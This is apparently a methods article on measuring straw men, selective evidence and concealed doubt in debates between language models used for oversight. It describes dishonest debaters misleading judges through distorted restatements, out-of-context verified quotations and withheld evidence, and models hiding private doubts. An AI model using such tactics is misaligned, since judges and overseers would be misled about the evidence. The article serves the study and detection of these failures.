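# Detecting and Measuring Straw Men and Selective Evidence in Debates Between Language Models

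## What counts as representing an opponent faithfully

In a debate between language models, two or more of these text-generating AI systems, called debaters, argue about a question, reading and replying to what the others wrote. Often a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the debate and decides which side is right or argued better. The transcript is everything the debaters wrote, in order.

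*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for debate between language models. In debate for oversight, a judge uses the competing arguments to assess answers that the judge could not produce or check alone. In debate for answer generation, the models revise their answers after reading one another's, aiming for a better joint result. Debaters undermine both purposes when they misdescribe each other or the evidence. A debater may attack a position its opponent never took, cite only the studies that suit its side, or present a shaky conclusion as a firm one.

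Much of the vocabulary for model debates comes from philosophers, who have long catalogued distortions of an opponent's position in newspaper columns, interviews and classrooms. A definition that works well for a newspaper column may need to be more precise before anyone can score a model with it.

### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the version with a judge as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

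"AI Safety via Debate" uses a holiday example to show how refutation should work. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument out of all those that could be made about the two places, but can put some trust in it because each side had a strong incentive to attack the other's weakest point.

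The debate only works if each reply answers the statement before it. If Bob had replied that Alice thinks nobody can get into Bali, the debate would have turned to a question nobody raised, and Alice would have had to use one of her few statements to return to the original one. A judge who rereads the transcript can catch a misquotation like this, whereas checking a claim about passports takes outside knowledge.

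Recent results suggest that judged debate is worth protecting, at least for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of about 100 words each. Human judges picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer, the judges did not improve. Results were mixed when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The human gain of 16 points is substantial but not large enough to withstand much manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu,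 Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulative styles of argument, one of them built on straw men and six other fallacies, moved human verdicts by 8.6 points in debates about detective stories.

### Debate to reach a better answer

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for answer generation. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers with a request to update its own, and the cycle repeats. Three copies debating for two rounds answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, against 67.0% for a single copy. These figures are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT and are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the procedure.

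A sample exchange that Du and colleagues print suggests that models can misdescribe answers even in this kind of debate, where none of them has a side to win for. The puzzle concerns a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model wrongly took the number of emeralds to be 2(x − 35), where x is the number of rubies. In the next round it misdescribed its own solution as "twice the number of rubies minus 35", calculated 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 where the original formula gives 2 × (140 − 35) = 210, and arrived at a new wrong total of 560. One round later it adopted the other model's correct total of 595. The model dropped the brackets when it restated its formula and then reasoned from the restatement, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive.

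Omission does more damage when the models discuss contested issues. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background of each issue into short verifiable facts and marked those whose omission could change the judgment. They then distributed the facts among the agents and checked which ones still appeared after each round. In the worst case, with GPT-4.1 discussing news topics, the group's retention of critical facts fell by about 72% over three rounds. Gemini 3 lost between 22% and 38%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. It also depends on which facts count as critical, and human annotators agreed only moderately on that. Still, Wan and colleagues found that the remaining facts could give a misleading picture of the issue, which can happen without any agent stating a falsehood.

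An exchange can be distorted without changing the participants' positions. On 50 opinion questions, Qian compared each model's first choice of answer with its last and found the same choice in more than 90% of cases. The agreement that the models expressed, however, varied with their instructions. They labelled between 70.7% and 96.3% of their replies as strong agreement when told to be friendly, and between 9.5% and 19.3% when told to be hostile. A model that says "My colleague agrees with me" may therefore describe the wording of its colleague's reply accurately but misrepresent the answer the colleague keeps choosing.

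An attribution is a statement by one debater about what another said, holds or is committed to. Tone is too weak a basis for judging whether an attribution is faithful. The natural basis is the other debater's commitments, which are the propositions that others may hold it to because of what it said, openly or by clear implication.

### An invented case: dosing alerts

An example with an invented debate and invented studies makes the faults easier to compare. The question is whether dosing alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when a dose looks wrong, reduce medication errors in hospitals. The evidence pool, meaning all the material the debaters could use, contains 12 studies. Seven found fewer errors, three found no clear change and two found more errors.

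Debater A says that alerts probably help on wards with electronic records and that few studies have looked at other wards. A cites five of the favourable studies. Debater B replies, "my opponent claims alerts work on every ward", and cites both unfavourable studies and two of the three that found no clear change.

### Straw men and their relatives

B's reply contains a straw man, a distorted version of the opponent's position that is attacked as if it were the real one. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, distinguish the straw man's function, refuting the opponent, from its form, misrepresenting the opponent's position. Anyone testing a debate for straw men has to look for both. If B had misquoted A in passing and then argued about something else, that would be a false attribution but not a straw man.

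The function also explains why B's particular distortion is useful. A made a hedged claim about one type of ward, and two unfavourable studies out of twelve are weak evidence against it. But a single counterexample is enough to refute "alerts work on every ward", so changing the claim makes B's thin evidence look decisive.

A debater can misrepresent an opponent without changing any of their words. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified a version that works by selection, which philosophers now call the weak man. The debater attacks the opponent's weakest real argument as if it were the whole case. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on straw men, gives the example of a speaker who defends local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less and sustains local farm economies. The critic replies that the fuel savings in transport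 are tiny and dismisses the whole movement. Even if the critic is right about fuel, the other two reasons still stand. In the dosing debate, B would be attacking a weak man if it said, "One of my opponent's five studies lasted only a month, so the case for alerts collapses."

In a hollow man, a debater invents a position that nobody in the debate put forward and attacks it as the opponent's. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, list it as a third form beside the straw man proper and the weak man. Its usual sign is a phrase such as "some say", which doesn't identify who holds the view. For example, B might say, "Some people want software to replace pharmacists, and that would be reckless." In journalism, a hollow man is hard to prove because somebody somewhere may hold the view. A tester who has the full transcript of a debate can at least establish that neither debater expressed it.

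The weak man is a particular problem for judged debate because the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed come close to permitting it. Under those rules, a debater need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Without this rule, a short debate could not stand in for the enormous number of arguments that bear on a question. The rule seems fair for a chain of reasoning, in which every link has to hold, but not for A's five studies, since refuting one leaves the other four intact. Irving and colleagues saw this problem for cases built from many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated it, but they did not test this. A tester therefore has to know which rules the debaters were following before calling a reply a weak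 man.

Not every instance of these forms is a fault. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a music teacher tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat, which distorts the truth but focuses her attention on her intonation. Another speaker, discussing the arguments against gay marriage, picks out the silliest, about a man marrying his box turtle, without suggesting that the better ones fail too. According to the paper, such moves become fallacious when the speaker uses them to close the argument prematurely and to portray the opponent as incompetent. On this account, the fault lies partly in the conclusion the speaker draws. A detector that checks only the restatement will therefore flag some harmless exaggerations, although a debater who is trying to win seldom exaggerates the other side's claim for a reason as benign as the teacher's.

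The opposite error is the iron man, which makes the opponent's case better than it was. Improving one side's case in this way can create a straw man of its critic. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of a television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to all tax rises was consistent with Ronald Reagan's tax rises. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency than before it. That claim is much more defensible, but Cantor had not made it, and presenting it as his made Stahl's accurate question look ill-informed.

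Something similar could easily happen when a third model summarises a debate. Suppose A protests about "every ward", and the summary reads, "B warns that results vary between wards, while A disputes B's wording." The summary gives B a sensible position that it never stated and makes A's justified complaint look like a quibble. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls*, an iron man is also fallacious when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, when dealing with it would take time from more important issues, or when it encourages further bad arguments from the same speaker. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) treats the line between appropriate and inappropriate cases as a limit on the virtue of open-mindedness.

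Aikin and Casey state that a straw man depends on an audience unaware of the misrepresentation, and that the only way to detect it is to know the correct representation. The same applies to the other forms. When one debater attributes a claim to another, the correct representation is in the transcript, so a tester can compare the restatement with the original words. To detect a weak man, the tester has to know the opponent's whole case, because a single sentence does not show which part was weakest.

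### Selective evidence and concealed doubt

Selective evidence, or cherry-picking, is true evidence chosen in a way that misleads about the whole pool. Both debaters in the dosing example do this. A reader who saw only A's five studies would think the research unanimous, and a reader who saw only B's four would think that no study had favoured alerts. Together, the nine cited studies include five favourable, two without clear change and two unfavourable, which is close to the proportions in the pool. So a measure of selection can give quite different results for a single debater and for the debate as a whole. The two selections nearly cancel here by chance, and this would not help a judge who took one side's list to be complete.

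An experiment by Irving and colleagues isolates selective evidence unusually well because it involves no language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. With six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels picked by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to commit to a false digit in advance. The figure fell to 74.4% when the opponent could adapt its claim during the game.

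The liar's remaining successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels containing ink, so the honest side could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. An opponent can correct selective evidence only when the correcting evidence is available to it. If a test gives the debaters a one-sided pool of evidence, they will lose marks for a fault in the set-up.

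Concealed doubt is uncertainty that a debater has but leaves out of its argument. A would be concealing doubt if it dropped the word "probably" and said flatly that alerts help on wards with electronic records, but gave a hedged answer when asked in private. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports something close to this in group discussions where a few participants kept repeating a false claim. The experimenters recorded each agent's private answer alongside its public speech. Agents that still gave the right answer in private often did not defend it in public, and agents that had privately abandoned it rarely said so. The public transcript alone would not have revealed this, which makes concealed doubt a different kind of problem from a straw man. However, a private answer is also model output, and Qian cautions that no single measure of this type establishes what a model believes.

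Debaters need some reason to voice their doubts, since doubt can look like weakness. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, pleading ignorance could always win, and the debate would be useless. In the dosing example, A admits that other wards are little studied and deserves some credit for it. B leaves out this admission by restating A's claim as one about "every ward". This straw man makes A look overconfident, and a judge who relies on B's account will penalise A for a fault that A avoided.

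### Accuracy, charity and steelmanning

People who ask for a "fair" account of an opponent may mean any of three standards. An accurate restatement gives what the opponent said, including its limits and hedges. A charitable restatement gives the best reading when the opponent's words allow more than one. A steelman is the strongest version of the opponent's position, which may be stronger than anything the opponent said. The table applies the three standards to some possible restatements of A.

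| Restatement of A's case | Accurate? | Charitable? | Steelman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts work on every ward. | No | No | No |
| Alerts probably help on wards with electronic records; other wards are little studied; five studies found fewer errors. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A takes no position on wards without electronic records. | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Alerts probably help on wards with electronic records, and seven of twelve studies found fewer errors while only two found more. | No | No | Yes |

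The last restatement passes as a steelman because it is the best case that the pool allows. But it misreports what A said, because A cited five studies and never mentioned the balance of the other seven. The second restatement reports A correctly but is not a steelman, because it leaves out two favourable studies that a stronger advocate would have used.

Charity matters in the third row. "Other wards are little studied" could be a plain disclaimer, or it could hint that alerts would help there too if anyone studied them. The charitable reading is the disclaimer, since it is easier to defend. A strictly accurate report would keep A's own words and leave the question open. B's version fails on every count because even the least charitable reading of those words does not support "every ward".

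People disagree about which standard to aim for in argument. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger regards steelmanning as a useful skill for special occasions. He would prefer that each side try to pass the other's ideological Turing test by stating the opposing view so well that its holders take the speaker for one of their own. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* defends the reverse. Both essays are about how people should argue, and someone who wants to learn whether alerts work may well learn more from the steelman than from A's actual words.

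When testing a debate for misrepresentation, accuracy has to come before charity. Testers need charity only where the transcript supports more than one reading, and they should record which reading they chose so that others can dispute it. Steelmanning should be scored separately, if at all. Suppose B says, "my opponent's case rests on seven studies", and then points out that A has produced only five. If the scoring rewarded B for strengthening A's case, B would get credit for a false attribution that makes A look careless.

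## Setting up a debate so that claims and quotations can be checked

In any debate, a tester can check one debater's account of the other against the transcript. Statements about the evidence are harder to check. The dosing example fixed the pool at 12 studies, so anyone could see that both debaters had left some out. Real debates rarely come with such a list, so the tester has to create one before the first speech. The tester also has to decide how much of the pool the judge may see, whether to set up a check on the debaters' quotations, and which records to keep.

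### Choosing the evidence pool

The simplest pool of evidence is a closed text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The tester can also read it to find what each side left out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that the judges were unlikely to have read. The detective stories that Liu and colleagues used are another option.

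The judge should not already know the answer, because a judge who does can ignore the debate, and then a distortion will not affect the verdict. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information. On nine of ten standard question sets, the judge did worse after reading a debate than a single model answering directly.

When a debate is about an invented world, nobody has prior knowledge of the facts, and whoever writes the world can list every fact that bears on a question. But everything in the description is true by stipulation, so the debaters never have to deal with a bad study or two sources that disagree.

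Using web pages brings those problems back, but the tester no longer has a complete list of the evidence. If the debaters search the live web, the pool can change between runs, and a debater may omit a study because it never found it. Saving a fixed set of pages beforehand solves part of this.

Debates can also be set up without documents. In the mathematics debates of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), nobody may search, run code or use a calculator. The judge may accept standard undergraduate results, but must reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. The judge is also warned that the debater might cite results that don't exist. The transcript should then contain everything the judge needs, although the judge still decides which results count as standard.

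| Evidence pool | What a tester can measure | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed text | Exact quotation; which relevant passages each side omitted | Conflicts between sources; answers that no passage states |
| Invented world | The same, with no prior knowledge to interfere | Judging the quality of real evidence |
| Saved web pages | Choice among real sources, good and bad | Certainty that the pool is complete |
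| Live web search | Searching and citing under realistic conditions | Exact repetition; telling omission from failure to find |
| No documents | Whether the argument holds up on its own | Any measure of selective evidence |

### How the verified-quote tool works

Khan and colleagues gave two models the same story and a question about it. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They wrote at the same time, for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the arguments. A small program checked the quotations as follows:

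1. The debater puts special tags around any words it copies from the story.
2. The program strips the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and converts both to lower case.
3. It searches the story for the same unbroken string of words.
4. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds the string and as unverified if it doesn't. Words in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags, skip the check and count as unverified.
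5. The debaters see the labels in the next round. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.
6. The judge's instructions say to trust only verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested whether model judges used the labels by changing them in finished transcripts and leaving the words alone. With the first versions of the judges' instructions, the judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Once the instructions were stricter, the judge's accuracy fell when the correct side's quotations were labelled "unverified" and stayed high when the wrong side's were. Any tester who adds labels to a transcript can easily run the same test.

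The matching rule rejects paraphrases and passages joined by an ellipsis. But because it ignores punctuation, it would accept a question quoted as a statement. It would also accept "he stole the money" from a sentence that reads "nobody believes he stole the money". The program could also crop quotations itself. When a model produced too few arguments of the right length, it shortened the long ones, sometimes in the middle of a quotation, and sent the remaining fragment to be checked.

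### Why judges still erred

In these debates, model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without a debate, the figures were 48% and 60%. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the adviser. Accuracy was then 54% for models and 78% for people. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo and the experiments ended in January 2024, so the figures for models are out of date, but the design is still useful.

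Quotations contributed much to judges' accuracy. In a separate comparison with a model judge, accuracy was lowest when the debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Adding free prose to the quotations therefore helped the side with the wrong answer. A quotes-only debate resembles the pixel game of Irving and colleagues and isolates selective evidence equally well. It can't be used to study straw men, though, because debaters who can only quote the story cannot restate each other's positions.

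Human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 cases, or 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read each of these transcripts with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and assigned each error one or more causes. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the debater never used a line in the story that would have settled the question, and some debaters repeated old quotations instead of finding new ones. In 26% of the errors, the correct side had not properly answered its opponent, in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 26% the answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation.

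A tester who only counts omitted passages will find plenty on the honest side. Testers should also record which side each omitted passage would have helped, because a debater that leaves out a passage against its position may be misleading the judge, while one that overlooks its own best passage is arguing badly.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, and no opponent can supply a passage the adviser leaves out. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. The adviser quoted plausible lines and avoided the damaging ones. When questions produced nothing, the judge could not tell whether the adviser was hiding contrary evidence or none existed.

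### Exact quotations that mislead

A sample debate in Khan and colleagues' paper shows how a debater can mislead by quoting the story. The question is about Teena, a friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie. The correct answer is that the two hike to look for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch, while the wrong answer is that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

The debater with the wrong answer quoted a long explanation of isotopes that Eddie gives in the story, and the program verified the quotation. But Eddie gives it later, over dinner, after Teena's mother asks him what a radioisotope is. The opponent quoted the mother's question and pointed out the change of scene. The first debater then fell back on a vaguer claim, that talk of isotopes runs through the whole story and so Teena is learning all along.

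The check confirmed that the words were in the story, but the debaters disagreed about where they appeared. (A debater can also quote an opponent's words out of context, which is a form of misattribution.) Here the opponent happened to notice, but a tester can rely less on luck by having the program record the position of each quotation and save the sentences on either side. Showing the judge those sentences would probably have exposed the trick at once, but it would also have given the judge more of the story and so changed the experiment.

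### Giving the judge a few facts to check

The judge could also look some things up, and in theory a few checks could be enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of queries a judge needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether debates between real language models behave this way.

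An experiment with invented worlds, also from 2026, gives some reason for caution. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened the economy by forcing the Compact to develop iron smelting while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer focused on the Compact's loss of imported tin.

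Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not read the description of the world, but it could submit a limited number of factual assertions to an oracle, another model that had the description. The oracle was supposed to reply "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

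| Queries allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Two queries raised the number of dishonest wins against the larger judge from about 6 to about 30 out of 318. To find out why, the experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them.

About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when it asked the oracle about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle wrongly answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and did not mention any dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made an accurate statement look like a lie.

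About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors followed a correct "yes" from the oracle. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the whole case. For anyone studying selective evidence, this is the more worrying failure, because the judge was misled about what the facts showed even though every fact had been checked and confirmed.

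The perfect result with twenty queries is weak evidence because it comes from only 39 debates. A judge that fails 1.9% of the time, the rate with no queries, would get through 39 debates without an error nearly half the time. The experiment therefore cannot show that twenty queries are better than none. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without queries, so they could improve its accuracy only slightly. This high accuracy suggests the wrong side's arguments were easy to see through.

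The experimenter is unsure how much to conclude. The wrong "no" answers look like a flaw in this oracle that a better design might fix, and the larger judge was already fairly resistant to irrelevant facts. But people also misunderstand fact checks and trust a speaker too much after one true statement, so greater ability may not remove the problem. It is also unclear whether the smaller judge did badly because the debaters were stronger than it was or because it was too weak for the task. Until someone settles these points, it seems sensible for an oracle to return the passage behind its reply, so that the judge can see the basis for a "no".

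### Citing the web

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated whether claims about COVID-19 were true, citing web sources. The judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical views about the pandemic, and they could question the debaters between rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When judges heard from a single adviser instead of two debaters, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

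The ten-point gap between the two final figures probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The rise of 6.9 points during the debates doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is the safer figure to quote. The judges could not open the sources and had to rely on what the debaters said about them, so even that rise is not evidence that anyone checked the sources.

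The researchers collected the top 15 search results for each claim in advance, so the debaters did not search the live web either. The researchers deliberately included misinformation so that the false side had something to cite, then had GPT-4o expand the short search extracts into longer passages. If GPT-4o added something, a debater could report a passage faithfully and still misreport the original page.

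The word "verified" also means less in this study than in Khan and colleagues' work. Debaters put "verified evidence" tags around their own key points and added a link, but the published procedure includes no program that compares the tagged text with the linked source. A tester who borrows this format should rename the tag or add a check.

Errors can be hard to interpret when the evidence comes from the web, as one debate about antibodies shows. The claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19, and the dataset labels it false. One debater cited a British study in which 43% of male plasma donors had enough antibodies for a trial, against 29% of female donors. The other conceded that men may produce more at first, but argued that their levels fall faster. The judge switched from "false" to "true", explaining that the second debater had changed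 the subject and admitted the point. This counts as a mistake, but the verdict looks reasonable from the transcript. The cause could be selective evidence from one side, poor argument from the other, or a claim too vague for a true-or-false label. A closed text with a carefully chosen question would have left less doubt about the cause.

### What to log

A transcript alone often records too little to show how a distortion arose. Khan and colleagues had each debater plan in private notes before writing, and advised it to list possible quotations there. Such a list can show that a debater considered a damaging passage but left it out. In their main experiments, the debater also produced 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. If the tester keeps only the winning draft, nobody can tell whether a distortion came from the debater's usual behaviour or from the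 selection.

Instructions matter just as much. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede, so the absence of concessions in those debates is little evidence about the models. Rahman and colleagues told their debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". In some variants, Khan and colleagues told a critic model to have the debater remove any quotation that accidentally helped the other side, which is an instruction to select evidence.

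The judge's reasoning needs a separate record. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes model judges that restated a debater's claim as if they had verified it. In programming tasks, such shortcuts accounted for most of the cases in which some of the weaker judges accepted a wrong solution. A log of the judge's actual look-ups is the easiest way to tell whether it checked a claim or only said it had.

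A usable log contains at least:

- a saved copy of the whole evidence pool, with the original of anything that a model summarised or expanded
- the full instructions to debaters, judges and any helper models, including assigned sides and rules about conceding
- every turn in order, with private notes, discarded drafts and any cuts made for length
- for each quotation, the result of the check, its position in the source and the sentences around it
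- for each query, the exact question, the reply and the passage behind it
- the judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate, with written reasons
- model versions and settings, and which debater the judge saw first

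## Checking a restatement against what the opponent said

A program can confirm that a debater quoted a sentence correctly, but debaters mostly restate each other in their own words. When Debater B says that Debater A "claims alerts work on every ward", there is no quotation to look up, so someone has to find what Debater A said and decide whether the restatement means the same thing.

Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, give a detailed procedure from argumentation theory for checking a restatement against what the opponent said. They designed it for students of political and legal arguments and illustrated it with disputes between people. They did not measure how often two readers who follow it agree, and their paper does not show how well it works on debates between models.

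### The nine-step test

The test begins with one speaker's attack on another's argument. In outline, the reader should:

1. Identify the proposition under attack.
2. Decide whether it stands for the opponent's conclusion, for one of the premises, or for the inference that joins them.
3. Search for the opponent's original words.
4. If there are none, ask the attacker for a passage that supports the attribution.
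5. If the attacker has no such passage, reject the attack.
6. If there are original words, compare them with the proposition under attack.
7. Test whether the two are equivalent by trying to derive the proposition from the original words.
8. If they are not close enough, conclude that the attacker has committed a straw man.
9. If they are close enough, conclude that there is no straw man.

A hollow man normally fails at step 5, because the attacker has nothing to produce. Steps 6 and 7 are the hardest, because Walton and Macagno set no threshold for "close enough".

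Step 4 reverses the usual burden of proof in conversation. Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, argue that listeners presume a quotation correct until somebody disproves it, which leaves the person quoted to disprove it. Without a record, a dispute over what was said can end in deadlock. Courts allocate the burden of proof partly according to which side has access to the evidence. In a model debate both sides have the transcript, so the attacker can easily point to the relevant turn. The tester should also not treat silence as agreement, because a debater with 100 words left may have better uses for them than correcting a misquotation.

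### Conclusions, premises and inferences

Step 2 matters because an attacker can distort any part of an argument. In a textbook case that Walton and Macagno discuss, a citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements because they encourage teenagers to drink. A representative of the alcohol industry replies that people have been drinking for thousands of years and nobody can get them to give it up. The representative is attacking a much weaker conclusion, that people should stop drinking, instead of the citizen's conclusion about advertising.

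The representative's reply implies that the citizen wants people to stop drinking, because it only makes sense as a refutation if the citizen holds that view. The representative never states this outright, so a tester who searches for phrases such as "my opponent claims" will not find the attribution.

Walton and Macagno add that the reply still has some value. If nobody can get people to give up drinking, nobody can get teenagers to give it up either, which is some reason to doubt that a ban would achieve much. A reply can misrepresent the opponent and still contain a relevant argument, so the tester should record both the misrepresentation and the argument.

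In another of their cases, the attacker misstates a premise. The first speaker calls the government's social policies inefficient because several scientific studies, including a recent one in sociology, exposed major faults. The second finds it funny to call them inefficient "based on just one scientific study". This restatement keeps the conclusion but reduces the evidence from several studies to one. The original does mention one particular study, so a careless reader checking the restatement would find some support for it.

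A restatement can also distort the speaker's inference. Suppose a speaker explains that a motion won a majority in parliament but failed because too few members were present for a valid vote. The opponent is "sad to hear" that majority rule no longer applies there. This reply gets the facts right but treats majority rule as having no exceptions, which the first speaker did not do. Walton and Macagno leave open whether such cases count as straw men. It seems simplest for a tester to count them as misrepresentations and label them separately.

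### What a speaker's words commit them to

Few restatements repeat the original exactly, so the reader has to decide what else a speaker accepts by saying something. Walton and Macagno call the reasoning involved argument from commitment. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- The speaker's words or actions show a commitment to one proposition.
- Generally, anyone committed to that proposition is also committed to a certain other one.
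- So this speaker is committed to the other one.

Two critical questions test the argument. First, what evidence shows the original commitment, and is there any evidence against it? Second, is this case an exception to the general link between the two propositions?

Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, distinguish a speaker's commitments from private beliefs, so the concept of commitment suits debaters who argue for an assigned side. Speakers can withdraw open commitments, so the tester should use the record at the time of the attack. If A narrows its claim in round two, an opponent who quotes the broader claim exactly in round three may misrepresent A.

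Some implied commitments follow from the meaning of the words, so the speaker cannot deny them without contradiction. If A says that alerts reduced errors on three wards, A is committed to there being at least three wards. Other commitments depend on context, and the speaker can disown them. "Few studies have looked at other wards" may suggest that A has no opinion about those wards, but A could add "though I expect alerts would help there too" without contradicting itself.

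The weaker kind can be hard to settle, as a remark by Al Gore shows. In a 1999 television interview, Gore, then US vice-president, said that in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and critics reported that he claimed to have invented it. Walton and Macagno give arguments on both sides. Saying that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb doesn't suggest that he built it, but saying that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening an international court does suggest that he opened it. Gore's next sentence listed other political initiatives, which favours the reading that he wasn't claiming to have invented the Internet.

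Walton and Macagno conclude that the remark was at best ambiguous and that critics who chose one reading should have justified their choice. They call this obligation the burden of quotation and concede that it still needs precise rules. Until those rules exist, testers would do well to allow "ambiguous" as a verdict alongside "faithful" and "unfaithful".

### Taylor's table and Trevor-Roper's reply

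In 1961 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper published a savage review of *The Origins of the Second World War*, by his Oxford rival A. J. P. Taylor. Taylor answered with an article, "How to Quote: Exercises for Beginners", built around an eleven-row table that set statements from the review beside the passages in the book they supposedly described.

One row concerns what Western statesmen should have done about Hitler's "modest demands". According to the review, Taylor thought that "they should have conceded them all". In the passage beside it, a visitor from the German War Ministry tells the British in July 1939 that Hitler responds only to deeds. The British ignore the advice, try to balance firmness and conciliation, and get the balance wrong. Taylor does not call the demands modest or recommend conceding them in this passage.

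Trevor-Roper replied that he had been summarising a thesis. He argued that no single quotation can refute a summary, because a summary draws on many passages, and that Taylor's "bewildering inconsistencies" made the thesis hard to pin down. He defended some of the rows but not the one about Hitler's demands. Walton and Macagno think the reply looks weak as rhetoric, but they accept its main point and consider the table less decisive than it looks. Taylor also picked the passages on the right of the table, and a debater who complains of a straw man has an incentive to choose the passage that makes the restatement look worst.

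A reader can still check a summary against more of the original text. In *A Controversy Re-examined* (1963), Thomas did this as a third party, comparing Trevor-Roper's summary of Taylor's book with several passages in it. Trevor-Roper had written that Taylor's heroes were the statesmen who recognised German claims, Ramsay MacDonald and Neville Chamberlain. Taylor approved of MacDonald's attitude to Germany in the 1920s but did not praise his actions in the 1930s. He also described speaking for England in September 1939 as a task "of which Chamberlain was incapable". The summary therefore conflicts with several passages that Taylor did not select to rebut it.

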